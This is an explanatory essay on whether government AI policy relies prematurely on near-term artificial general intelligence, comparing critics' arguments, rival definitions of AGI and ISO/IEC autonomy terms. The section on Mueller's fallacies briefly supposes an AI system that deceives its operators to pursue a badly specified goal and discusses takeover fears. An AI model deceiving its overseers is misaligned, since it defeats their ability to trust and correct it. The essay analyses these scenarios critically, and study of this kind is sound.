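# Is AI policy built on premature assumptions about near-term artificial general intelligence?

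## The claim and the argument behind it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, such as writing, programming, planning and research. Definitions vary, so whether anyone has built it yet depends partly on the definition. Some companies that train the largest AI models say they are close to building it or already have. Governments have to decide how much to believe these claims when they write AI strategies, budgets and laws, and some critics think governments have believed too much too early.

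Superintelligence is a hypothetical system that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. It lies beyond AGI, although some authors use the two terms interchangeably, as in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the US Marine Corps University. An AGI timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive, and the useful ones give probabilities over a range of years instead of a single date. "Near-term" means within about five years of the statement under discussion. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* defines them by comparison with "today's most advanced models". Because that definition moves with the technology, a law about frontier models always applies to some models, whether or not AGI ever arrives.

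Eryk Salvaggio made the critics' case in a March 2025 essay, *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, which asked why policymakers act as if it were (Salvaggio, 2025). Salvaggio is an artist and researcher who was then a fellow at the online magazine Tech Policy Press. Two months earlier, Donald Trump had announced the Stargate data-centre project beside the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle. Salvaggio's evidence that AGI is not close is mainly a survey in which 76% of AI researchers doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce it. That finding concerns a method and is only indirect evidence about timing. He suggests that politicians believe the companies anyway because they face tangled problems and would like a machine that solves them, and that the public then pays.

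Salvaggio describes six "traps" of pursuing AGI, which he takes from a paper he wrote with other researchers. People use the same word to mean different things, which hides their disagreement. Pressure to show progress towards a vague goal encourages bad science. Because the goal sounds purely technical, people overlook the choice of values behind it. Researchers follow the available money and data, regardless of merit. Governments put off hard decisions in the hope that AGI will settle them later, which Salvaggio calls "generality debt". His example is burning more energy now in the expectation that AGI will fix the climate. Finally, people outside the field, such as trade unions, get little say in its direction.

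Salvaggio offers much less evidence about governments themselves. His main example is a conversation between the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, a former AI adviser in the Biden White House, in which the meaning of AGI shifted several times. He names no statute or budget that depends on AGI arriving soon.

He does not number his steps either, but the argument comes down to this:

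1. Governments make policy that relies on AGI arriving in the near term.
2. That reliance is premature, because the available evidence does not support so early a date.
3. The reliance does harm.

Therefore governments should build AI policy on the systems that exist.

The three premises don't fully support the conclusion. Somebody could accept them all and still want a government to keep a modest plan for AGI in reserve. Salvaggio seems to accept this. In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* (2025), he wrote that "anticipatory work is important" and that advance measures can prevent catastrophes if they start from a realistic view of present technology. So the conclusion is best read as a claim about where most of the effort should go.

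### What would confirm or refute each premise

A policy relies on near-term AGI if it would lose its justification once everybody knew that AGI was decades away. This test applies to one measure at a time. A fund to support workers displaced by AGI by 2030 would have no purpose without the early date. A duty on developers to report serious security incidents would still be justified, because present systems can cause such incidents. The best evidence for reliance would be legal texts, impact assessments and budget documents that use the early date to justify a measure. Measures whose stated reasons hold for existing systems would count against it. Speeches are weaker evidence in either direction, since a minister can talk about AGI and then sign a bill whose justification doesn't depend on it.

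*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, argues that if AI progress stagnated for a long time, analysts would pay less attention to AGI timelines and more to the wider research system, innovation policy and technological competition. A government programme that would look much the same in that case does not rely on near-term AGI.

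A subtler version of the reliance premise is harder to test. In his October 2025 essay, Salvaggio describes policy meetings where many participants privately regard AGI as speculative but everyone uses a vocabulary that believers developed. Options such as treating AI as a matter of corporate power and product design then drop out because they sound off-topic or "political". On this account, officials could base policy on AGI without believing in it, and the text of the resulting law would not show it. Testing this would require drafting histories, or interviews about the options that nobody pursued. Salvaggio draws on his own experience of conferences and policy discussions, which makes the mechanism plausible but doesn't show how common it is.

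An assumption is premature if the evidence at the time does not support it, even if it later comes true. Suppose a mayor buys sandbags after dreaming of a flood, and the river floods that week. The sandbags were useful, but the assumption was premature because the mayor's only reason for it was a dream. Suppose the mayor of the next town buys sandbags because the weather service gives an 80% chance of flooding, and the river does not flood. The money was wasted, but the decision was sound and the assumption was not premature, because the forecast supported it.

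*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) recounts that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, estimated in 2011 that there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. The arrival or absence of AGI by then will not prove whether he had good grounds for that estimate. Whether a policy is premature likewise depends on what surveys, forecasts and tests of AI systems indicated when a government adopted it. A measure can therefore be premature when a government adopts it and reasonable to keep three years later, or the reverse.

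How much evidence a policy needs also depends on what it assumes. A government that cuts its training programmes because it expects AGI to do the work by 2030 needs good evidence for that date. If it pays a small team to watch for signs of AGI, it needs only enough evidence to show that the possibility is worth watching. Showing that near-term AGI is unlikely is therefore an argument against the cuts, but it is not enough to show that the team is unjustified. A good part of the disagreement seems to arise because one side is thinking of the first kind of policy and the other is thinking of the second.

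To confirm the harm premise, one would have to show that money, attention or legal protection would have gone somewhere better if officials had expected AGI later. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies, cites the Reagan administration's Strategic Computing Initiative as a precedent. In the 1980s, the initiative spent a billion dollars on general advances in AI, partly from fear of Japan, and failed by its own standards. This shows that governments can lose a lot of money on the promise of general machine intelligence, but it is only one case and doesn't show what the same money would have achieved elsewhere. The harm premise would fail if measures taken with AGI in mind turned out to be useful anyway, or if being unprepared would do much more harm than preparing too soon.

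### The complaint in 2023

Holland Michel (2023) raised objections before Salvaggio did, in *Recalibrating assumptions on AI*, a study of the assumptions behind national AI strategies. The London policy institute Chatham House published it in April 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. Drawing on those strategies, draft laws, the technical literature and an expert roundtable, he identified four beliefs that he thought had become dogma: that AI is intelligent, that more data makes for better AI, that states are in a race, and that engineers can build ethics into AI. In an article for The Independent, he wrote that dozens of countries, "from China to Chile", have policies with such flaws.

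His objection to the word "intelligent" comes closest to the AGI question. Governments commonly define AI as technology that does what ordinarily requires human intelligence, and he argues that this definition is so wide that it extends policy beyond existing systems to ones that may be years away or may never exist. In the version of the chapter that Chatham House published online, he writes that the usual view of AI assumes that "significant advances are always imminent". Officials who think this way give hoped-for benefits the same weight as documented harms. His example is a strategy that lists more consistent bail and sentencing decisions as a potential benefit of risk-assessment software and human rights as a competing concern, although the harms are well documented and the evidence for the benefits is patchy. He also found that national strategies generally lacked any plan to limit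 the state's losses if the boom ends.

Holland Michel goes further in one sentence, claiming that some governments assume as a matter of policy that AI will keep improving until it reaches AGI. The evidence in his footnote does not support so strong a claim. In the British strategy he cites, the government promises to "take seriously the possibility" of AGI, which does not commit it to a date or even to expecting AGI. The 2019 Finnish report does give a period, but it says only that AI may reach human-level performance in most tasks in 20 to 50 years, so in 2039 at the earliest. These documents show that AGI had entered official planning, but the critics need later evidence to show that governments were relying on its early arrival.

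The paper contains an argument about risk that later critics have used less than they might. Holland Michel argued that a critical attitude will often do far less harm than acting unquestioningly on an optimistic assumption that turns out to be wrong. This is persuasive for assumptions about benefits, because a city that waits a year for better fraud-detection software loses little, while a wrongly accused family may lose a great deal. It does not settle what to do about pessimistic assumptions, since someone who fears AGI can use the same reasoning to say that precautions do little harm compared with a disaster. Holland Michel was also careful about dates, allowing that breakthroughs "could be right around the corner" if the boom was still in its early days.

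### Who makes the claim, and what they want

By June 2023, the British online magazine Spiked had already made the same complaint for opposite political ends. *The problem with AI apocalypticism* (2023) blamed a "doomsday narrative" about superintelligence for the demand for regulation, and accused the European Union of leading the rush. Holland Michel wanted stricter scrutiny of AI, including the option of refusing some uses outright, while Spiked wanted less interference. The EU is a poor example, because the European Commission had proposed its AI law in April 2021, two years before the alarm that Spiked blamed for it.

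Since then the claim has attracted people who agree on little else. Critics of industry power are probably the largest group. The AI Now Institute calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments" because its promise is so large that it can be used to justify any sacrifice and to excuse governments from dealing with present harms. The institute says US administrations of both parties have helped the industry through investment, executive power and a refusal to regulate. Hanna and Bender's *The Myth of AGI* (2025) objects in particular to the public money spent because of that promise. Truthout's *AI Techno-Utopianism and Doomsday Threats Distract From Big Tech’s Current Harms* (November 2026) applies the same argument to the latest round of alarm and identifies the mass rollout of ordinary, unreliable systems as the main danger. These critics want governments to confront the large companies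 now.

Civil-liberties organisations have also published versions of the argument. The best-known is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for a project on democratic freedoms. They see AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal, rather than as a separate species. In a companion piece summarised by the Berkman Klein Center (2025), they argue that AGI is not an "actionable threshold", because the large effects of AI will depend on its slow spread through the economy. This objection differs from Salvaggio's. If they are right, even a correct forecast of AGI would be a poor guide to policy, and governments would do better to watch adoption. A group of scientists has also complained about official claims about AGI in a letter to Ursula von der Leyen,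 the president of the European Commission.

Some security analysts make the claim for their own reasons. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), Jon Lindsay of Georgia Tech puts the chance of AGI in 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at approximately zero. He thinks that contractors and AI firms benefit from stories about a race for superintelligence, and that these stories distract armies from duller problems, such as overconfidence in automated systems and officers' dependence on them. His estimate rests on a demanding definition of AGI, a single system that exceeds people in all areas, and on a philosophical argument that computers cannot care about anything. A machine might do most office work well without caring about it, so the estimate does not apply to the looser definition of AGI. The military problems he lists do not depend on the estimate.

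In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, published in March 2026, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, argued that people who warned of imminent AGI in order to slow the industry had sped it up by helping to persuade the White House that the technology was vital to national survival. He offers this as a partial explanation and cannot show what officials would have done without the warnings. *The twilight of tech unilateralism* reports that Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, has also argued, with Selina Xu, that the United States should stop obsessing over AGI. This puts Schmidt on the same side as the AI Now Institute, even though the institute cites him as an example of someone who uses the promise of AGI to excuse the climate impact of data centres.

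Advocates of lighter regulation still use the argument too, but doubt about when AGI will arrive doesn't settle how strictly governments should regulate. The Hindustan Times column *Will the AI frenzy add up to anything?*, from September 2026, lists obstacles to superintelligence (power supply, chips and the practical know-how that no text contains) and concludes that American laboratories should carry on with their work. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't*, published the same month, is just as doubtful about AGI and human extinction but calls for regulation because criminals and hostile states can already misuse existing systems.

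The opposite complaint, that governments prepare far too little, grew louder in the autumn of 2026. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports a post by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, announcing that "superintelligence is arriving" and that the next year would matter greatly. Wang was reacting to an unverified claim that a mathematician at Anthropic had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model, but the politicians who answered him had broader concerns. Representative Yassamin Ansari demanded a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, and Senator Bernie Sanders cited warnings from leading scientists. In *Going faster will only slow AI down*, Thornhill makes a more moderate case for stronger safeguards, arguing that a disaster without them could lead to a public backlash and bad laws.

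If these people are right about what governments are doing, the premise that policy relies on near-term AGI is doubtful, since a state that ignores AGI can hardly be planning around it. Truthout agrees with them on legislation, saying that the panic of 2026 produced few laws in the United States because lawmakers were afraid of falling behind China. The AI Now Institute would reply that the reliance shows up elsewhere, in subsidies and in the rules that governments decline to write. Spiked looked for it in European regulation. Both complaints could be true of the same government if it spent on the promise of AGI but did almost nothing about its dangers.

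## What counts as artificial general intelligence

Mark Gubrud first used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article about military technology. He meant systems that rival the human brain and can replace human intelligence wherever industrial or military operations would otherwise need it. Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularized the term among computer scientists in 2001, using it for a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2023) reviews nine definitions and points out that Legg and Goertzel's leaves open which tasks and which people count. Current definitions address this with different measures: paid work, rank among skilled adults, scores on cognitive tests, or performance in whole occupations.

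### Paid work

The best-known definition comes from OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system that only matches people would not qualify. The Charter doesn't specify whether "most" refers to occupations, hours worked or wages paid, and these would give different answers. If physical work counts, a system that could replace every office worker might still fall short. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI means to include physical work, because the company closed its robotics division in 2021. They also object that a system produces economic value only once somebody deploys it, so laws or customs could keep a capable system from ever qualifying.

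OpenAI has defined AGI in several ways. A 2024 copy of its *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses the wording "generally smarter than humans", which leaves out the earlier references to autonomy and work. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft reportedly contained a third definition, under which OpenAI reaches AGI when its systems can generate at least $100 billion in profit. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) rejects this kind of measure because a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent.

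The contract gave the definition legal force, since Microsoft held exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology until AGI. In October 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, and that its own rights to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032 even if AGI came first. In a joint statement of February 2026, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the companies left the contractual definition and the procedure unchanged. So two companies with billions at stake did not rely on the definition alone to decide whether AGI had been reached. In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles, which according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) focus less on a future AGI and more on the present. OpenAI's *Our principles* still uses the term, however, when it mentions "other AGI efforts" with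 which the company may need to work on safety.

### Rank among skilled adults

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind think it is a mistake to define artificial general intelligence by a single threshold. They propose five levels of performance above "no AI", and at each level they separate narrow systems, which do a defined set of tasks, from general ones.

| Level | Minimum performance | Narrow example | General systems in 2023 |
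|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | The image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | 99th percentile of skilled adults | AlphaGo, which plays Go | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None |

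From level 2 upwards, a system is compared with people who have the skill being tested, so a test of English writing uses adults who are literate and fluent in English. A general system has to reach the threshold on most cognitive tasks and may do far better on some. It also has to be able to learn new skills and know when to ask a person for help, but it doesn't have to perform physical tasks. It has to be capable of the work, even if nobody has used it for that work yet.

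Two people could agree on everything a system can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI, partly because they set the threshold at different levels. Morris and colleagues place the OpenAI Charter's definition at about level 4 and several older definitions, including Legg's, at level 2. The claim that chatbots were already AGI in 2023 fits level 1.

The scheme does not include a test. It deliberately leaves open which tasks to include and what share of them a system must pass, specifying only that the share would be very high and probably below 100%. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, concluded that the systems of about 2024 were still only Emerging AGI. As *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts, they also objected that the scheme has five grades of performance but treats generality as all or nothing. They would grade generality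 as well, by the number and variety of tasks that a system has mastered. In May 2026 *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the scheme, found that existing tests still missed much of human cognition and lacked sound comparisons with people, so two and a half years after the scheme appeared there was no good way to tell whether a system had reached level 2.

### Scores on cognitive tests

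Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI able to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Hendrycks's co-authors include Gary Marcus and Eric Schmidt, who have both complained about talk of imminent AGI, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. People with very different expectations about when AGI will arrive can evidently agree on a definition.

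"A Definition of AGI" turns its one-sentence definition into a score using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which groups human abilities by how people's scores on different tests vary together. The paper takes ten broad abilities from the theory and makes each worth up to 10%. A system that scores 100% counts as AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
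| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storing | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieving | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The tests resemble those psychologists give people. To check whether a model can store memories, a tester might mention an address in the morning and ask for it later that day. In one of the speed tests, the model draws as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds.

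"A Definition of AGI" acknowledges that weighting abilities equally is a choice and warns that the total score can mislead. A system could score 90% and still have "amnesia", so the paper recommends publishing the whole profile. It mentions only in passing that a score of 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list, which many well-educated adults have not. A professor who cannot keep a beat, for example, would lose a point for rhythm. The numerical test is therefore stricter than the one-sentence definition it is supposed to express.

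The definition from Hendrycks and colleagues also differs from the DeepMind levels in how it treats workarounds. Current systems make up for poor long-term memory by taking in huge amounts of text at once, and for unreliable recall by searching for facts. Morris and colleagues care about what a system can do and not how it does it, so a workaround that works would count. Hendrycks and colleagues think workarounds create an illusion of generality, and predict that they will fail on jobs where a worker has to build up knowledge over days or weeks. This disagreement is partly about facts. If systems with good notes did those jobs well, an employer would have little reason to care how they remembered things.

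"A Definition of AGI" does not present its AGI score as a forecast of automation. It uses a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. According to the paper, such systems could arrive before or after AGI.

### Performance in whole occupations

Forecasters need a definition that can be checked later. For the expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), AGI means AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Morris and colleagues use the same percentile for Expert AGI, but require a system to reach it only on most tasks. Requiring it in every occupation is much harder to satisfy, because falling short in a single one is enough to delay AGI, and because an occupation usually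 includes long projects and dealings with other people that are difficult to break into separate test questions.

Other forecasters use less demanding definitions. FutureSearch, which compares the predictions of several AI researchers, uses "Most purely cognitive labor is automatable at better quality, speed, and cost than humans". This definition includes cost, which the Charter omits, and requires only "most" of that labor to be automatable. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises the definition on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, as both too strict and too lax. A system that could do every remote job might fail because the definition requires robotics, while one that could do few remote jobs might pass because it does not require long projects or original scientific insight. Forecasts made under these definitions are of different events, so their dates differ.

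### GPT-6 Astra as an example

OpenAI began to release its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026. Whether it is AGI depends on the definition and, under most definitions, also on evidence that nobody has published.

Astra is at least an Emerging AGI on the DeepMind scale, since the ChatGPT of 2023 already was. It could well be a Competent AGI too, but showing that would require comparing it with the median skilled adult on a wide range of tasks, including learning new skills. High scores in mathematics or programming alone aren't enough to show it.

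Astra has no published score from the ten-ability test. In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. If Astra stores new memories no better than GPT-5 did, it cannot score above 90%, even with full marks on the other nine abilities. A tester would also have to decide how much of the surrounding software counts as part of the model, which can change the score a great deal. On one set of interactive puzzles, the ARC Prize Foundation (September 2026) measured Astra at 62.7% in the foundation's standard set-up and 99.9% with context-management features that OpenAI had designed.

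The Charter's definition requires a trial on a representative sample of paid work, with little supervision and a comparison with human professionals doing the same jobs. No such trial of Astra seems to exist. OpenAI's own account of its progress suggests less autonomy than the Charter requires. *Research acceleration* (September 2026), published a few days after Astra's release, announced that the company had reached an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction.

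Astra almost certainly isn't AGI by the forecasting panel's definition. Showing that a system qualifies would require comparing it with professionals in every non-physical occupation, but a single occupation in which the best tenth still do better rules it out. Research is one such occupation, because Astra still works like an intern who needs direction.

If the lowest of the DeepMind levels is enough to count as AGI, the evidence shows that Astra qualifies. Nobody has shown that it qualifies under the Charter, the ten-ability test or a level-2 standard.

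### The argument that AGI is already here

Some people think the lowest level is enough. In a 2023 essay, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, the researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that generality is the essential property of AGI and that large language models were already general enough to qualify. The models could discuss a wide range of topics and perform many kinds of task, in several languages and with images as well as text. They could also pick up a new task from a few examples or none.

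Morris and colleagues replied that a model needs performance as well as breadth. If it can write code or do mathematics, but not reliably, it is not general enough. This was a good answer in 2023, but it has become weaker since. On a test that Hendrycks and colleagues later devised, GPT-4, from 2023, scored zero out of ten for on-the-spot reasoning and four for mathematics. GPT-5 scored seven for reasoning and got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing.

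A defender of the claim can now put it more strongly than it was first stated, by arguing that the remaining gaps are specific and that people with similar gaps are still intelligent. A woman who can no longer form new memories after a brain injury, for example, is still a general intelligence. Morris and colleagues themselves accept that individual people are generally intelligent even though they perform unevenly. The defender can therefore argue that machines should not be held to a higher standard.

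*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a proposal for judging claims that AGI exists, contains the best reply. It examines a strong version of the claim, which compares AI with a well-educated adult. That comparison has to cover all of the adult's abilities, including memory, and the systems that Hendrycks and colleagues tested do not match such an adult on all of them, so the claim fails by its own standard. The test scores are from 2025, however, and retesting with a current model could change the result.

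The example of the woman with amnesia also shows a limit of the argument. She is intelligent, but she could not hold most jobs without a great deal of help, and an employer would be wrong to ignore this because she is intelligent. Similarly, "AGI is already here" can fairly describe how broad these systems are, but a government can't learn anything about jobs or security from it. If AGI arrived in 2023, a minister who expects it by 2030 must be using a different definition, and it would be useful to know that definition.

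### The case against AGI as a goal

That confusion is the starting point of the paper from which Salvaggio took his six traps. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, presented it at ICML, one of the main conferences on machine learning. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Research goals should be specific, and the people they affect should have a say in them.
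2. Talk of AGI aggravates six obstacles to choosing such goals.
3. A better definition would not remove these obstacles, because people want AGI as a single grand goal and because the term already carries too many hopes and fears.

Therefore researchers should stop treating AGI as the main goal of their field.

The six obstacles are Salvaggio's traps: the illusion of consensus, the "supercharging" of bad science, the pretence that technical goals are free of values, the "goal lottery" (in which luck or incentives decide what researchers pursue), generality debt, and the routine exclusion of outside communities and disciplines. The paper's example of bad science is a study that treated a model's ability to link objects with their visual context as evidence of "imagination". Its example of a goal chosen because of incentives is the Charter's focus on economic value. Under generality debt, the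 paper lists eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning and notes that most papers leave the intended meaning unstated.

The illusion of consensus, in which a shared word hides disagreement, matters most for policy. *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?* (Hendrix, 2025), an interview with Margaret Mitchell and two of her co-authors, starts with the launch of Stargate, where Masayoshi Son of SoftBank told President Trump that AGI was coming "very, very soon". Mitchell wondered what listeners thought he meant. If he meant Emerging AGI, his prediction had already come true by the DeepMind levels. If he meant the forecasting panel's version, he was predicting that machines would beat the best professionals in every office job within a few years. An official who agreed with him could have been agreeing to either claim. Because the term is familiar, nobody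 feels the need to ask what it means, and the disagreement emerges only when somebody has to write a budget or a law.

The paper does not seek agreement on one definition. It compares AGI to privacy and fairness, whose meanings people dispute because they hold different values, and it treats such disputes as healthy when people conduct them openly. It credits Morris and colleagues with avoiding the illusion of agreement by setting out the disagreements.

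A vague term can still refer to something real. Nobody can say exactly how much money makes a person rich, but some people are clearly richer than others, and a tax office can deal with that. AI systems have likewise become more capable on a broad range of tests. On an index by the research organisation Epoch AI that combines many such tests, the best model rose from about 126 in March 2023 (GPT-4) to about 162 in June 2026 (Claude Fable 5), and nobody had to define AGI to measure that. I think this is enough to show that governments can't ignore the subject just because the word is vague. But it is a poor answer to Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, who don't deny the progress, because the index doesn't show where the threshold for AGI is or what would happen once a system reached it.

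Premise 2 is the weaker part of the argument. In the interview, Blili-Hamelin says that every problem in the section on bad science exists independently of AGI. The paper claims that talk of AGI makes these problems worse, but it supports this causal claim with examples and no measurements. In one example, researchers neglected neural networks for decades, for reasons that turned out to be misguided, while the industry bet on programs built from hand-written expert rules. This suggests that the field can fall into the traps without talk of AGI. If the field must have a unifying goal, the paper suggests "supporting and benefiting human beings". That is at least as vague as AGI, although the paper argues that there are established ways to check whether a technology meets people's needs.

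The paper also addresses researchers, so applying it to governments assumes that officials fall into the same traps. That is plausible for the illusion of consensus, but less clearly so for the other traps.

### Mueller's three fallacies

Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, goes further in his own *The Myth of AGI*, which shares its title with Hanna and Bender's essay. He traces the fear that AGI will escape control and destroy humanity to three connected fallacies: unlimited generality, anthropomorphism and omnipotence. The scenario requires a machine that can do anything, has human-like desires such as self-preservation, and has power over the physical world because of its intelligence. If any of these is impossible, the scenario cannot happen in that form, and policies that depend on it lose their justification.

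Mueller's objection to unlimited generality mostly doesn't apply to the definitions above, because none of them requires a machine that can do everything. The Charter specifies "most" work, Morris and colleagues most cognitive tasks, and Hendrycks and colleagues the abilities of one educated adult. Even the forecasting panel's "every occupation" is a long but finite list. The objection applies better to looser descriptions, such as the reference in a 2024 TIME essay to machines that can learn and perform "any cognitive task that a human can".

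The definitions don't depend on anthropomorphism, though it is a real temptation. Morris and colleagues explicitly leave out consciousness and feelings. Not every fear about loss of control requires a machine with human desires, either. Morris and colleagues mention a system that deceives its operators to achieve a goal that people specified badly. Such a system needs only a faulty instruction and the ability to carry it out, not a wish to survive. Whether real systems would behave like this is an empirical question that Mueller's point about human motives can't settle by itself.

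Mueller is most persuasive on omnipotence. Intelligence alone does not give anyone a factory, an army or a power station, and stories of sudden takeover often skip the steps in between. But a system can do serious damage with a single skill, such as helping a criminal attack a hospital's computers. Mueller's argument therefore counts against policies that assume an unstoppable machine, but it barely affects the case for policies that deal with particular dangers or with the automation of office work. Nor does it refute the general trend in capabilities, because machines can keep getting better at paid work without ever becoming general in his unlimited sense.

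### Naming capabilities instead

A government that accepts part of either critique can write its rules around specific capabilities instead of AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues describe some candidates. "Pandemic AI" can engineer and produce new pathogens that could cause a pandemic. "Cyberwarfare AI" can plan and carry out complex attacks on infrastructure such as power grids. "Recursive AI" can do all AI research without human input and so produce much more advanced systems. Any of these could come before or after AGI, so a law triggered by AGI might come too late, or might be too broad if it treated AGI's arrival as proof of all these dangers.

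This is close to Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' call for specific goals, although they were writing about research. People who take AGI very seriously often reach similar recommendations. The TIME essay urged Washington to prepare for AGI, then proposed government access to information about the most powerful systems and mandatory security against theft. It added that such measures "would be sensible even if AGI weren't a possibility". Under the test for reliance on near-term AGI, these proposals count as ordinary policy.

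Some decisions are harder to divide up this way. A finance ministry that wants to know whether income tax will still raise enough money in 2040 has to consider how much human work machines might replace overall, and it can't work that out from a list of dangerous skills. It needs a broad concept, but "Replacement AI" or the FutureSearch definition would serve it better than the term AGI alone, because both mention cost. A machine that can do an accountant's job for ten times the salary might satisfy the DeepMind levels but have almost no effect on tax revenue.

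## Automated, highly automated and autonomous in technical standards

The OpenAI Charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems", so applying that description requires knowing what "autonomous" means. Published engineering standards define the word, along with "automated" and "highly automated", but their definitions conflict. Two vehicles help to illustrate the conflict: a car with a motorway pilot, which drives on the motorway while its owner reads a book but may prompt the owner to take over, and a driverless taxi that works in only one city. Most people would probably call the taxi autonomous, and some engineers would agree, but under the main international standard on AI vocabulary it is only automated.

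### The ISO/IEC vocabulary

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published that vocabulary in July 2022 as ISO/IEC 22989. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) is free to read and gives companies, officials and the writers of other standards a common language. The European standards bodies approved it in June 2023 "without any modification", according to the endorsement notice in ISO/IEC's European edition (2023). The standard does not bind legislators, but the European bodies' members, including the national bodies of Germany and France, had until the end of 2023 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

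Under the standard, a system is automated if it "functions without human intervention" under specified conditions. A dishwasher qualifies, and so does the taxi. Autonomy requires much more, because the system must be "capable of modifying its intended domain of use or goal" and do so "without external intervention, control or oversight". If a company assigned an autonomous taxi to carry passengers in Leeds, the taxi could, on its own, move to Manchester or switch to delivering parcels.

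The opposite of autonomy is heteronomy, from the Greek for "another's law". A heteronomous system operates "under the constraint of external intervention, control or oversight". The definition doesn't require the outside party to be a person, so the taxi would be heteronomous if a dispatch computer could recall it.

Clause 5.13 arranges these ideas on a single scale:

| Level | Name | What the system does |
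|---|---|---|
| 0 | No automation | Nothing by itself; the operator has full control |
| 1 | Assistance | Helps the operator |
| 2 | Partial automation | Runs some sub-functions by itself while an outside agent stays in control |
| 3 | Conditional automation | Does a specific job for a sustained period while an outside agent stands ready to take over |
| 4 | High automation | Carries out parts of its mission without outside intervention |
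| 5 | Full automation | Carries out its whole mission without outside intervention |
| 6 | Autonomy | Can change its domain of use or its goals without outside intervention, control or oversight |

Levels 1 to 5 are all heteronomous, which looks odd at level 5, where nobody intervenes. The AI Standards Hub, a British website about AI standards, refers to a draft of this table and describes heteronomous systems as ranging "from no external control to direct control", which sounds like a contradiction. The most sensible reading is that somebody else still decides what the system is for, so the taxi may complete every trip alone but can't change its purpose.

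*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a paper on standards for general-purpose AI, cites the ISO/IEC definition as an example of defining autonomy as "the absence of human oversight". Under that definition, however, a system is autonomous only if it can change its goal or domain without oversight. A dishwasher running overnight while the household sleeps has no oversight, but it isn't autonomous because it can't change its goal or domain.

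The definition also fits awkwardly with the rest of the standard, in which an AI system produces outputs "for a given set of human-defined objectives". An autonomous AI system would have to start with objectives that people gave it and then be able to replace them. Even an AI agent is only an "automated" entity in this vocabulary. Level 6 therefore seems reserved for machines that nobody sells intentionally, although a design fault could place a system there.

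### General and narrow AI in the same standard

ISO/IEC also define AGI, or "general AI", as a type of AI system that "addresses a broad range of tasks with a satisfactory level of performance". Narrow AI handles defined tasks to address a specific problem. According to an accompanying note, people often use AGI in a stronger sense, for systems that can do "all tasks that a human can perform".

Clause 5.2 traces the two terms to an earlier philosophical debate about "strong" AI, which would truly understand what it does, and "weak" AI, which only manipulates symbols. The standard treats that debate as irrelevant to people who build AI and prefers "general" and "narrow", which describe what a system can do. It classes the AI systems of its day as narrow and leaves open whether general AI will ever be technically feasible.

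ChatGPT came out four months after ISO/IEC 22989 was published. Because the standard's definition of AGI requires only breadth and satisfactory performance, today's systems arguably meet it, even though the same document describes general AI as something that might never work. They don't satisfy the stronger sense in the note. An official could accurately quote the standard to support either the claim that AGI is here or the claim that it may be impossible.

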